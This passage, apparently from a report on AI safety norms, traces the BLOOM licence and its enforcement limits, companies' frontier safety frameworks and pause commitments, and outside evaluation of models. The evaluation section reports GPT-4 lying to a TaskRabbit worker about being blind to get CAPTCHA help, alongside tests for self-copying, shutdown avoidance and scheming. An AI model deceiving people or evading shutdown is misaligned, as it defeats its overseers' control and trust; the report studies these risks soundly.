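The BLOOM licence lists thirteen banned uses. Some are crimes almost everywhere, such as exploiting children, and the first item bans anything illegal. Others go beyond what most laws required in 2022. Users may not publish the model's text without stating that a machine wrote it, or use the model to give medical advice or predict whether somebody will commit a crime.

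Anyone who shares BLOOM must include the licence's bans on harmful uses as "an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the next user, and must give that user a copy of the licence. The same duties apply to derivatives, which include altered versions of BLOOM and new models trained on its output to imitate it. If one company adapts BLOOM and a second company adapts the result, the second company's customers should still be under the original bans.

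Some of the bans also cover valuable work. A hospital that used BLOOM to help interpret test results would break the licence, however carefully it checked the answers. The RAIL Initiative advises people who think their restricted use is harmless to contact the licensor.

### What would happen if someone broke it

The sixth ban forbids using BLOOM to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Suppose a company called Larch adapts BLOOM and offers it as an online chatbot, and a customer uses it to write hundreds of abusive messages to a former coworker. If Larch has followed the licence, its own terms ban harassment, so it can close the customer's account the same day for breaking them. Contractor and colleagues considered cutting off an online service much easier than going to court.

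If the customer had instead downloaded the weights, there would be no account to close. BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to reach a copy on a disconnected computer. It would also have to discover that the abusive messages came from BLOOM, which would be hard because they would look like any others.

BigScience could in principle sue the customer. Contractor and colleagues identify two possible grounds, breach of contract and infringement of intellectual property. The second depends on what the licensor owns, and how copyright applies to AI is unsettled. The BLOOM licence also makes a lawsuit harder than necessary. It names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", not a single company with a legal department. It also makes the copyright permission irrevocable, with no clause ending it for misuse. The sample licence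 in the 2020 paper was much tougher, since it let the licensor terminate the agreement, disable the software and post a notice of the violation on its website for a year.

The harassed colleague has the best reason to sue but never signed anything. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) considered almost the same situation under the general version of the licence. He could not say whether the victim, BigScience or the company in the middle would have the right to act. He also could not say whether the company in the middle would have to act, because the licence obliges it to "require" its users to comply, which might mean suing them or only writing the rule down. He compared the victim's position to that of a non-profit that bought Vizio televisions and sued over the open-source code in them, arguing that it could enforce a licence between other parties.

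Even a successful lawsuit might produce only a promise to stop. The colleague would probably do better under ordinary harassment law. Mitchell thought the licence could have been made stronger by letting victims enforce the bans and requiring companies to report suspected violations. Because it lacked such terms, he wondered how far it was meant to stop abuse rather than express concern about it.

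Criminals have little reason to fear a licence that forbids harmful uses. People who already risk prison for making child abuse images will not stop because of a contract. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Thorn's first annual report found was popular with these offenders, came with such a licence.

### How many models carried the bans

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted licences on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It covered the 174,163 model repositories, or project folders, that stated a licence in January 2024.

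| Date | Repositories under a RAIL | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1 per cent |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10 per cent |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24 per cent |

Only Apache 2.0, at 38 per cent, was more common. Another 3,566 repositories used the licence for Meta's Llama 2, which has its own list of banned uses. In April 2023 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, began offering a RAIL to authors whose papers it accepted, according to AAAI's *RAIL License* (2023).

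The totals overstate how many developers chose the norm. The bans pass to every derivative, so one popular model can produce thousands of restricted repositories whose owners did not choose the bans. Text-to-image models were the largest group under these licences, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

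The researchers also compared 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's, and reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Nearly all the licences addressed discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, but they differed on medicine and military work. In interviews, four developers who had chosen such licences said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used. McDuff and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create RAILs, favoured the licences but warned that so many versions could confuse users. They proposed a standard form with optional clauses.

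Their figures measure how often developers attached a licence, not how often users obeyed it. A follow-up paper, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), called tools for checking compliance "urgently needed". Six years after the initiative began promoting the licences, their supporters could not say how well the bans on harmful uses worked.

### Meta and Google write their own terms

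Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, fourteen months after BigScience wrote the BLOOM licence. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* bans a long list of uses, including harassment, disinformation, weapons development and military applications. These bans overlap with those in the BLOOM licence, but the wording is mostly different. A cautious lawyer might ban fraud and violence anyway, so the overlap is weak evidence that Meta copied a RAIL.

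Meta's licence for Llama 2 added two commercial clauses that BigScience's licence for BLOOM did not have. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Nobody could use Llama 2 or its output to improve a rival language model. Fortune (2023) found the first clause at odds with the altruistic tone of Meta's announcement. Neither clause protects the public from harm. OpenRAIL licences, including BLOOM's, allow otherwise unlimited use and sharing as long as the bans on harmful uses remain.

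Google's terms for Gemma, its family of open models, are much closer to the BLOOM text. The *Gemma Terms of Use* requires distributors to include the bans "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreements, and Google reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". The definition of a derivative follows BLOOM's almost phrase by phrase, including the transfer of "patterns of the weights" and the use of "intermediate data representations". Some of the shared language, such as the rule about marking modified files, comes from Apache 2.0, which BigScience had also used as a base, but the passages about derivatives and remote restriction do not.

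Google's terms credit nobody, and its lawyers may have worked from a later licence in the same family. But the definitions match too closely for coincidence, and this is the best evidence in this case that a dominant developer borrowed from an originator. NVIDIA also uses nearly the same definition in one of its model licences.

DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese laboratory, told developers that it had modified its licence from OpenRAIL. The licence, dated October 2023, keeps nine of BLOOM's thirteen bans and adds one on all military use (DeepSeek, 2023). It leaves out the other four, which cover impersonation, medical advice, law enforcement uses and undisclosed machine-written text.

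| Term | BLOOM | DeepSeek, 2023 | Llama 2 | Gemma before version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributors must write the bans into their own agreements | Yes | Yes | No, but must pass on Meta's agreement | Yes |
| Licensor may end the licence for any breach | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Very large companies need permission | No | No | Yes | No |
| Users may train rival models on the output | Yes, but the bans can carry over | Yes, but the bans can carry over | No | Yes, but the bans can carry over |

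Meta and Google can end the licence and require the user to delete the model, which is a stronger remedy than BigScience had, but several of their bans are weaker. BLOOM's users must disclose that a machine wrote a text, whereas Llama 2's users must only refrain from presenting it as human work. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans false claims of human authorship only when the aim is to deceive. Where BLOOM bans medical advice, both companies ban unlicensed practice instead, and neither names crime prediction among its banned uses. These weaker bans partly fit Hockerts and Wüstenhagen's expectation that large firms adopt a norm in a less demanding form, though Meta also banned military uses, which BLOOM's list does not mention.

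### The open-source objection

Many programmers thought these licences broke the Open Source Definition, which predates the models and is the standard the Open Source Initiative uses to approve licences. The definition does not allow discrimination against people or "fields of endeavor", so it rules out a ban on military or police use. The makers of JSON, a common data format, had earlier required people to use their software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues concede that this requirement breaks the definition and is nearly impossible to enforce, since few people think of themselves as evil.

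The rule also has practical benefits. Programmers combine code from many sources, which is easier when every source allows every use. Version 3 of the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, forbids adding new restrictions, so a developer can't place GPL code under a RAIL. A company's lawyers must also read each unfamiliar list of bans before its engineers can use the model.

The licences' supporters define "open" differently. BigCode, a project that released code-writing models under an OpenRAIL licence, uses the word to mean royalty-free access, use and redistribution. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, part of a handbook for researchers, adds that open-source licences were designed for software and don't address what a trained model can do. On enforcement, Contractor and colleagues reply that all licences, including open-source ones, are difficult to enforce. They suggest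 that volunteers could publish lists of violations and find lawyers willing to work for free. They also expect companies' legal departments to obey the bans without being sued.

That last argument is sound but limited. A bank has assets and a reputation to lose, so its lawyers may well stop it from using a restricted model to score customers by their social behaviour. A licence is less likely to deter an anonymous harasser, who has neither. The licences should therefore work best on organisations that already follow rules, and against uses that are harmful but legal.

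Some open-source advocates were less hostile than the definition might suggest. An article from the software company Sonar, written when Stable Diffusion was new, said that the licence was not open source but might be the most important licence of the next three to five years, and encouraged readers to help improve it.

### The return to permissive licences

Developers began to return to permissive licences before the three years were over. In June 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released most of its Qwen2 language models under Apache 2.0 but kept its own licence for the largest (Willison, 2024). Most of the next generation also used Apache 2.0, though *More, Better Open Source Options* notes that two sizes still required special arrangements for commercial use. Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* presents the permissive licence as a way to spread the benefits of models that small organisations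 could not afford to train.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT License, which does not ban harmful uses. In the press release, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek said that non-standard licences "may increase the cognitive burden on developers". McDuff and colleagues had warned of this confusion a year earlier, but proposed a common RAIL as the remedy rather than removing the bans. In March, DeepSeek moved its general model, DeepSeek-V3, to the MIT License too, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models under Apache 2.0 that August.

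Google followed on 2 April 2026, when its *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new models would be the first in the family under Apache 2.0. Google said the licence offered "well-understood terms" and spared developers the need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Those terms included the list of banned uses. The announcement does not discuss misuse or explain why Google's most capable open models did not need the bans it had considered necessary for weaker ones. Older Gemma models, which developers had downloaded more than 400 million times by then, remain under the old terms.

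Competition for developers is the most likely explanation. A programmer choosing between two similar models will usually prefer the one that needs no legal review, and by 2026 several strong models needed none. Google named no competitor, so this is an inference from the dates and Google's emphasis on convenience. If it is right, a smaller laboratory did influence a dominant developer, but it did so by dropping the safety norm of forbidding harmful uses in its licence.

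Commercial restrictions have lasted better. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* kept both the use policy and the threshold of 700 million users. In August 2026 Alibaba released a mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, under Apache 2.0 but wrote a custom licence for its largest. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) describes a $50 million revenue limit for businesses that sell competing model services or coding assistants. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* interprets the free model as a way to attract customers who will later have to pay. Alibaba was evidently willing to impose unusual terms on developers to protect its own revenue.

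Meta and Google both wrote the norm into policy, which is how they rate on the scale of uptake. Meta gives an address for reporting violations, but a higher rating would require evidence that it acts on the reports, for instance by ending a licence. Without enforcement, a list of banned uses is a case of decoupling. Google dropped the written policy for its new models once simpler terms seemed more attractive to developers, so it did not keep the norm when it became a commercial disadvantage. Laws against fraud and harassment still apply to people who use Gemma 4. The change matters most for harmful uses that are legal, because only the licence prohibited them.

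## Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. It restricts the developer, whereas a licence restricts what users may do with a model after its release. Most frameworks contain if-then commitments, which require stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will release it only with filters that block such requests.

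### From a small evaluator to twelve companies

The idea of frontier safety frameworks came from ARC Evals, a small American non-profit team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the concept to METR's own work in 2023. METR has an interest in that claim, but *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also credits METR with doing much to popularise the idea. All three researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

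Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, on 19 September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. METR had no AI model to sell and Anthropic was still much smaller than Google, so this norm began with small organisations.

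OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, followed in July 2024.

Governments then set a deadline for publishing frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic published its own. xAI published a draft that month and a final version in August.

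By December 2025 METR counted twelve frameworks, including those of NVIDIA, the Emirati company G42, the South Korean company Naver and the Canadian startup Cohere. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing, most of them startups: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The leading American model developers had all published something. The norm therefore spread more reliably from small organisations to large ones than between small companies.

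The count of twelve also overstates how far the if-then commitment spread. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine frameworks, with none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Without a threshold, a framework has no condition to trigger a commitment and only describes the company's general precautions.

### One threshold at three companies

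Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for help with biological weapons, which makes it useful for comparing their frameworks. Suppose each company has trained a new model that its testers suspect could guide someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic asked whether the model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI asked whether the model gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. DeepMind asked whether the model helped people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Because OpenAI and DeepMind used fixed baselines, a rival's release of a dangerous model would not make their own models look harmless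 by comparison.

The three companies differ more in what they promise to do about the answer. The comparison below draws partly on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) wrote for SaferAI, a French non-profit, after reading all twelve frameworks.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
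| Testing | Full assessment at set intervals of time and of computing power | Tests designed to draw out the model's full ability, with a report to an internal Safety Advisory Group | Tests of the model, together with evidence from outside the model |
| Safeguards | ASL-3: filters on requests and answers, and protection against theft of the weights | Resistance to attempts to evade safeguards, monitoring of use, and access limits, but with specific measures listed only as "potential" | Measures that DeepMind "may include", and a recommended level of security |
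| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training of more capable models; withdraw a released model as a last resort | No release at the "High" threshold; halt development at the more severe "Critical" one | Has conditions for stopping, but no clear and binding commitment |

Under the firms' written frameworks, a suspicious result at OpenAI should block the release. At Anthropic it should have led to ASL-3 safeguards or a pause, and at DeepMind it would start a process whose outcome is harder to predict. Executives make the final decision at all three firms, and OpenAI's leaders may accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards.

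Companies began to act on this "if" in 2025. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to models for the first time that May. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This is the best evidence that frameworks influenced what companies did as well as what they published.

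Anthropic had expected the capability thresholds in its safety framework to work somewhat like a tripwire, but found them ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long trial that it supported in a real laboratory was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. It was able to do so because, by its own account, they did not cost an unreasonable amount.

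### Did Anthropic influence its rivals?

Anthropic says that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and DeepMind did so "within a few months". The timing is consistent with this, though eight months is longer than "a few" usually means. The frameworks also share a structure. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds, DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's thresholds each pair a dangerous ability with a set of precautions. Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

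The frameworks' wording gives less support to Anthropic's claim. OpenAI and DeepMind chose their own vocabulary, and their biological thresholds share no unusual phrase or definition with Anthropic's. Google's terms for Gemma matched the BLOOM licence far more closely.

DeepMind also had the main idea before Anthropic published its policy. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of DeepMind led the paper *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, whose co-authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals. It proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to continue training or to release them. The frameworks may therefore resemble each other because they have a common source. Professionals who read and wrote the same papers may have taken the same standard to their different employers,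 which would fit the pattern DiMaggio and Powell described.

Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, so OpenAI needed something in writing that autumn regardless of what Anthropic did. Alaga and colleagues describe a review that checked the companies' statements against 42 practices the government had proposed. But seven of the practices came under the heading "responsible capability scaling", and the government published them about a month after the Responsible Scaling Policy. Officials may therefore have been passing on an idea from METR and Anthropic.

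Anthropic's influence is most plausible for OpenAI, because OpenAI's framework came so soon after Anthropic's and had the same basic form. Influence on DeepMind is harder to show, because DeepMind had published its own version of the idea. For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the Seoul deadline explains the timing better than admiration for a competitor does. But the Seoul commitments called for the kind of document that Anthropic had written first, so the norm seems to have reached some large companies through governments, as with provenance labels.

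### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues turned risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its decisions. On each criterion, a company could score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. Definite commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

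| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The low scores are unsurprising, since the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent.

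The study calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the "frontier five" because they led in model capabilities. Microsoft and Amazon, large companies outside this group, have long experience of audits and board oversight, yet both scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI on governance. They may not have applied their experience to AI, or may have done so without describing it in their frameworks. They may also have felt less pressure to write detailed rules because their own models were less capable.

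Companies outside the five had the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 promised yearly external audits, Naver gave final decisions to its board or risk committee, and Amazon described its protection of model weights in the most detail. The researchers suggest that a company without a dangerous model may find it easier to publish an ambitious promise because it faces less pressure to carry it out. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place.

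The startups' frameworks give no evidence that small firms set the stricter standard. Magic published its framework before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did, but it and Cohere both scored near the bottom. Cohere left out risks from AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control, saying the research was still immature. Anthropic ranked first for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

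The scores also measure only companies' written policies. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, omitted those thresholds. This is a clear case of decoupling of policy from practice, and the change to the framework made the gap harder to see.

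### The promise to pause and its escape clause

The promise to pause is the most expensive part of a framework, because a pause of even a few months might let competitors take a company's customers. Under its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

The promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor were developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. From the second version, of October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the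 US government to regulate.

Other companies wrote similar exceptions. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta might not have to stop if a rival had an equally dangerous model. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, also from 2025, lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

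Stelling and colleagues report a worry that safeguards could decline collectively if each company keeps them only on condition that its rivals do the same. Suppose three companies have such policies and the first drops a safeguard to save money. The second may then drop it too, which gives the third two careless rivals to point to. All three companies could end up without the safeguard, even though the second and third followed their written policies exactly. Stelling and colleagues also report a reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

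DeepMind's 2025 revision weakened other promises too. DeepMind had said it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, but the revision says it "may" do so. The revision also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI made similar changes between its draft and final frameworks. It dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and the final version says xAI "may" notify law enforcement immediately, where the draft had required it to. Neither company gave a clear justification. Some of the changes may reflect experience, but without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or is retreating from its commitments.

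### Anthropic removes the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite without the pause commitment. Its main reason was that one company cannot control the overall risk. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it argued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also gave three reasons why the old design had become hard to keep:

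- The ambiguous test results made it difficult to persuade governments and rivals that a threshold had real significance.
- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND judged its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, to be "currently not possible".

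Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected it to anger people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger security, roughly enough to stop most state-backed thieves, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but it now begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear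 lead.

The change came at a convenient time. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make the case that it had addressed the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident of that. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not avoid the work in that case. Still, a company's promise is much weaker than it seems if the company can move a threshold as its models approach it.

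Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that theft by the few employees capable of it would hardly affect the risk. In 2024 it had admitted to several lapses, including an evaluation that finished three days late, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such small failures, which few companies do, but most of the revisions loosened its commitments.

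### A broken promise or an honest one?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment. Williams and Freund report that some complained the company had made it look more binding than it was, while others argued that the original promise was stronger than Anthropic later suggested. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this literally, and Anthropic did not correct them. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which include their own promise to stop, and this supports the critics' reading.

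Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first, because removing the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, and a report that admits high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they came to think it better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly and explain why. If it had kept the promise, it could have either paused and fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.

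That argument is persuasive about honesty, but it does not successfully defend the norm. If the pause was never likely, the most admired commitment in the first framework was weak from the start, and other companies copied a weak commitment. The two researchers also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

### What replaced the pause

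Anthropic offered two new practices in exchange. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it may miss without breaking a commitment. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing the results with those of outsiders it pays to do the same. The other practice is a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes a section in which its own model, Claude, reviews part of the assessment.

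Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel biological weapons so that it now covers models that could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

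In an appendix, Anthropic still conditionally promises to delay models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its rivals with such models can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. The appendix does not require a delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

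*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. On 30 November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei presents the company's actions that month as voluntary steps towards the laws he would like to see. Anthropic had deleted its promise to pause releases nine months earlier, which shows that a company can do more than its written policy requires, as well as less.

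Williams and Freund hoped that rivals would copy the Risk Reports and feared that they would instead use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. In March 2026 no other frontier company was explaining its decisions in this structured way. If others do so later, the law may be the reason, because developers must already give regulators in California and Europe much of the same information. OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI all weakened their terms in 2025, so version 3.0 cannot have caused those changes. Anthropic had widened its escape clause in 2024, before any of those changes, but it explained its 2026 retreat much more fully than DeepMind or xAI explained theirs.

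The leading developers' positions on the scale of uptake are as follows:

| Developer | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Practised | Applied stricter safeguards in 2025 and publishes Risk Reports, but removed its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | Practised, by its own account | Tests models against its thresholds, but may relax its rules if a rival is careless |
| Google DeepMind | At least written into policy | Made several of its commitments vaguer in 2025 |
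| Meta | At least written into policy | Published detailed threat scenarios, but ties its duty to stop to what rivals' models can do |
| Microsoft and Amazon | At least written into policy | Published by the Seoul deadline |
| xAI | Written into policy | Released Grok 4 without the model card that should have reported its test results |

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

All these companies published their frameworks before any American law required one. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, now requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

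Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, though smaller frontier developers have other duties under the law, such as reporting incidents. A practice that began with a non-profit team and a young company is therefore now required of large companies but not of startups. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks, according to Anthropic. Both Anthropic and GovAI's researchers credit the voluntary frameworks with helping to shape these laws. This is probably the norm's greatest success, because a company can no longer abandon the practice when it becomes inconvenient.

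SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds but makes it liable for breaking its own rules. A cautious lawyer would respond by promising less. Anthropic already keeps two documents, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework that it published in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary one because it was more comprehensive.

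The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The frameworks must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached, so companies have to plan for abilities that the model doesn't have. The code also contains a version of the promise that Anthropic removed. Signatories may continue with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, although they write the criteria for that judgement themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that refuse.

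## Testing by outside evaluators

A company with a frontier safety framework sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests itself and interprets the results. An outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims, can check whether the company's account is true. The theory of decoupling predicts that large developers will resist outside evaluation more than any other safety norm. Several have nevertheless given evaluators deeper access since 2023, though they still control much of what evaluators may see and publish.

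### From ARC Evals to government institutes

In early 2023 ARC Evals, the non-profit team that later helped design if-then commitments, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had left OpenAI the year before. The team checked whether a model could obtain money, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown. In one exercise GPT-4 messaged a worker on the job site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

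ARC Evals concluded that GPT-4 could not yet survive and spread by itself. But according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version. The result is weak reassurance, because fine-tuning might have brought out abilities that prompts did not.

ARC Evals left its parent organisation and became METR, an independent non-profit, in December 2023, according to METR's list of its work. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers don't share. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute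 access to major new models before and after release. Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which non-profits lack.

### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released product. Such access was enough for Reuters to show that Grok still undressed people in images, and for Indicator to count missing AI labels. But an account holder can't examine an unreleased model or read the reasoning that a company hides from users. The company can also close the account, and terms of service often forbid trying to evade safeguards, which safety testing involves.

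In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and other researchers published an open letter, later signed by more than 350 people, asking AI companies to protect outside evaluators. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the letter, proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts, for instance by letting an independent body approve them in advance.

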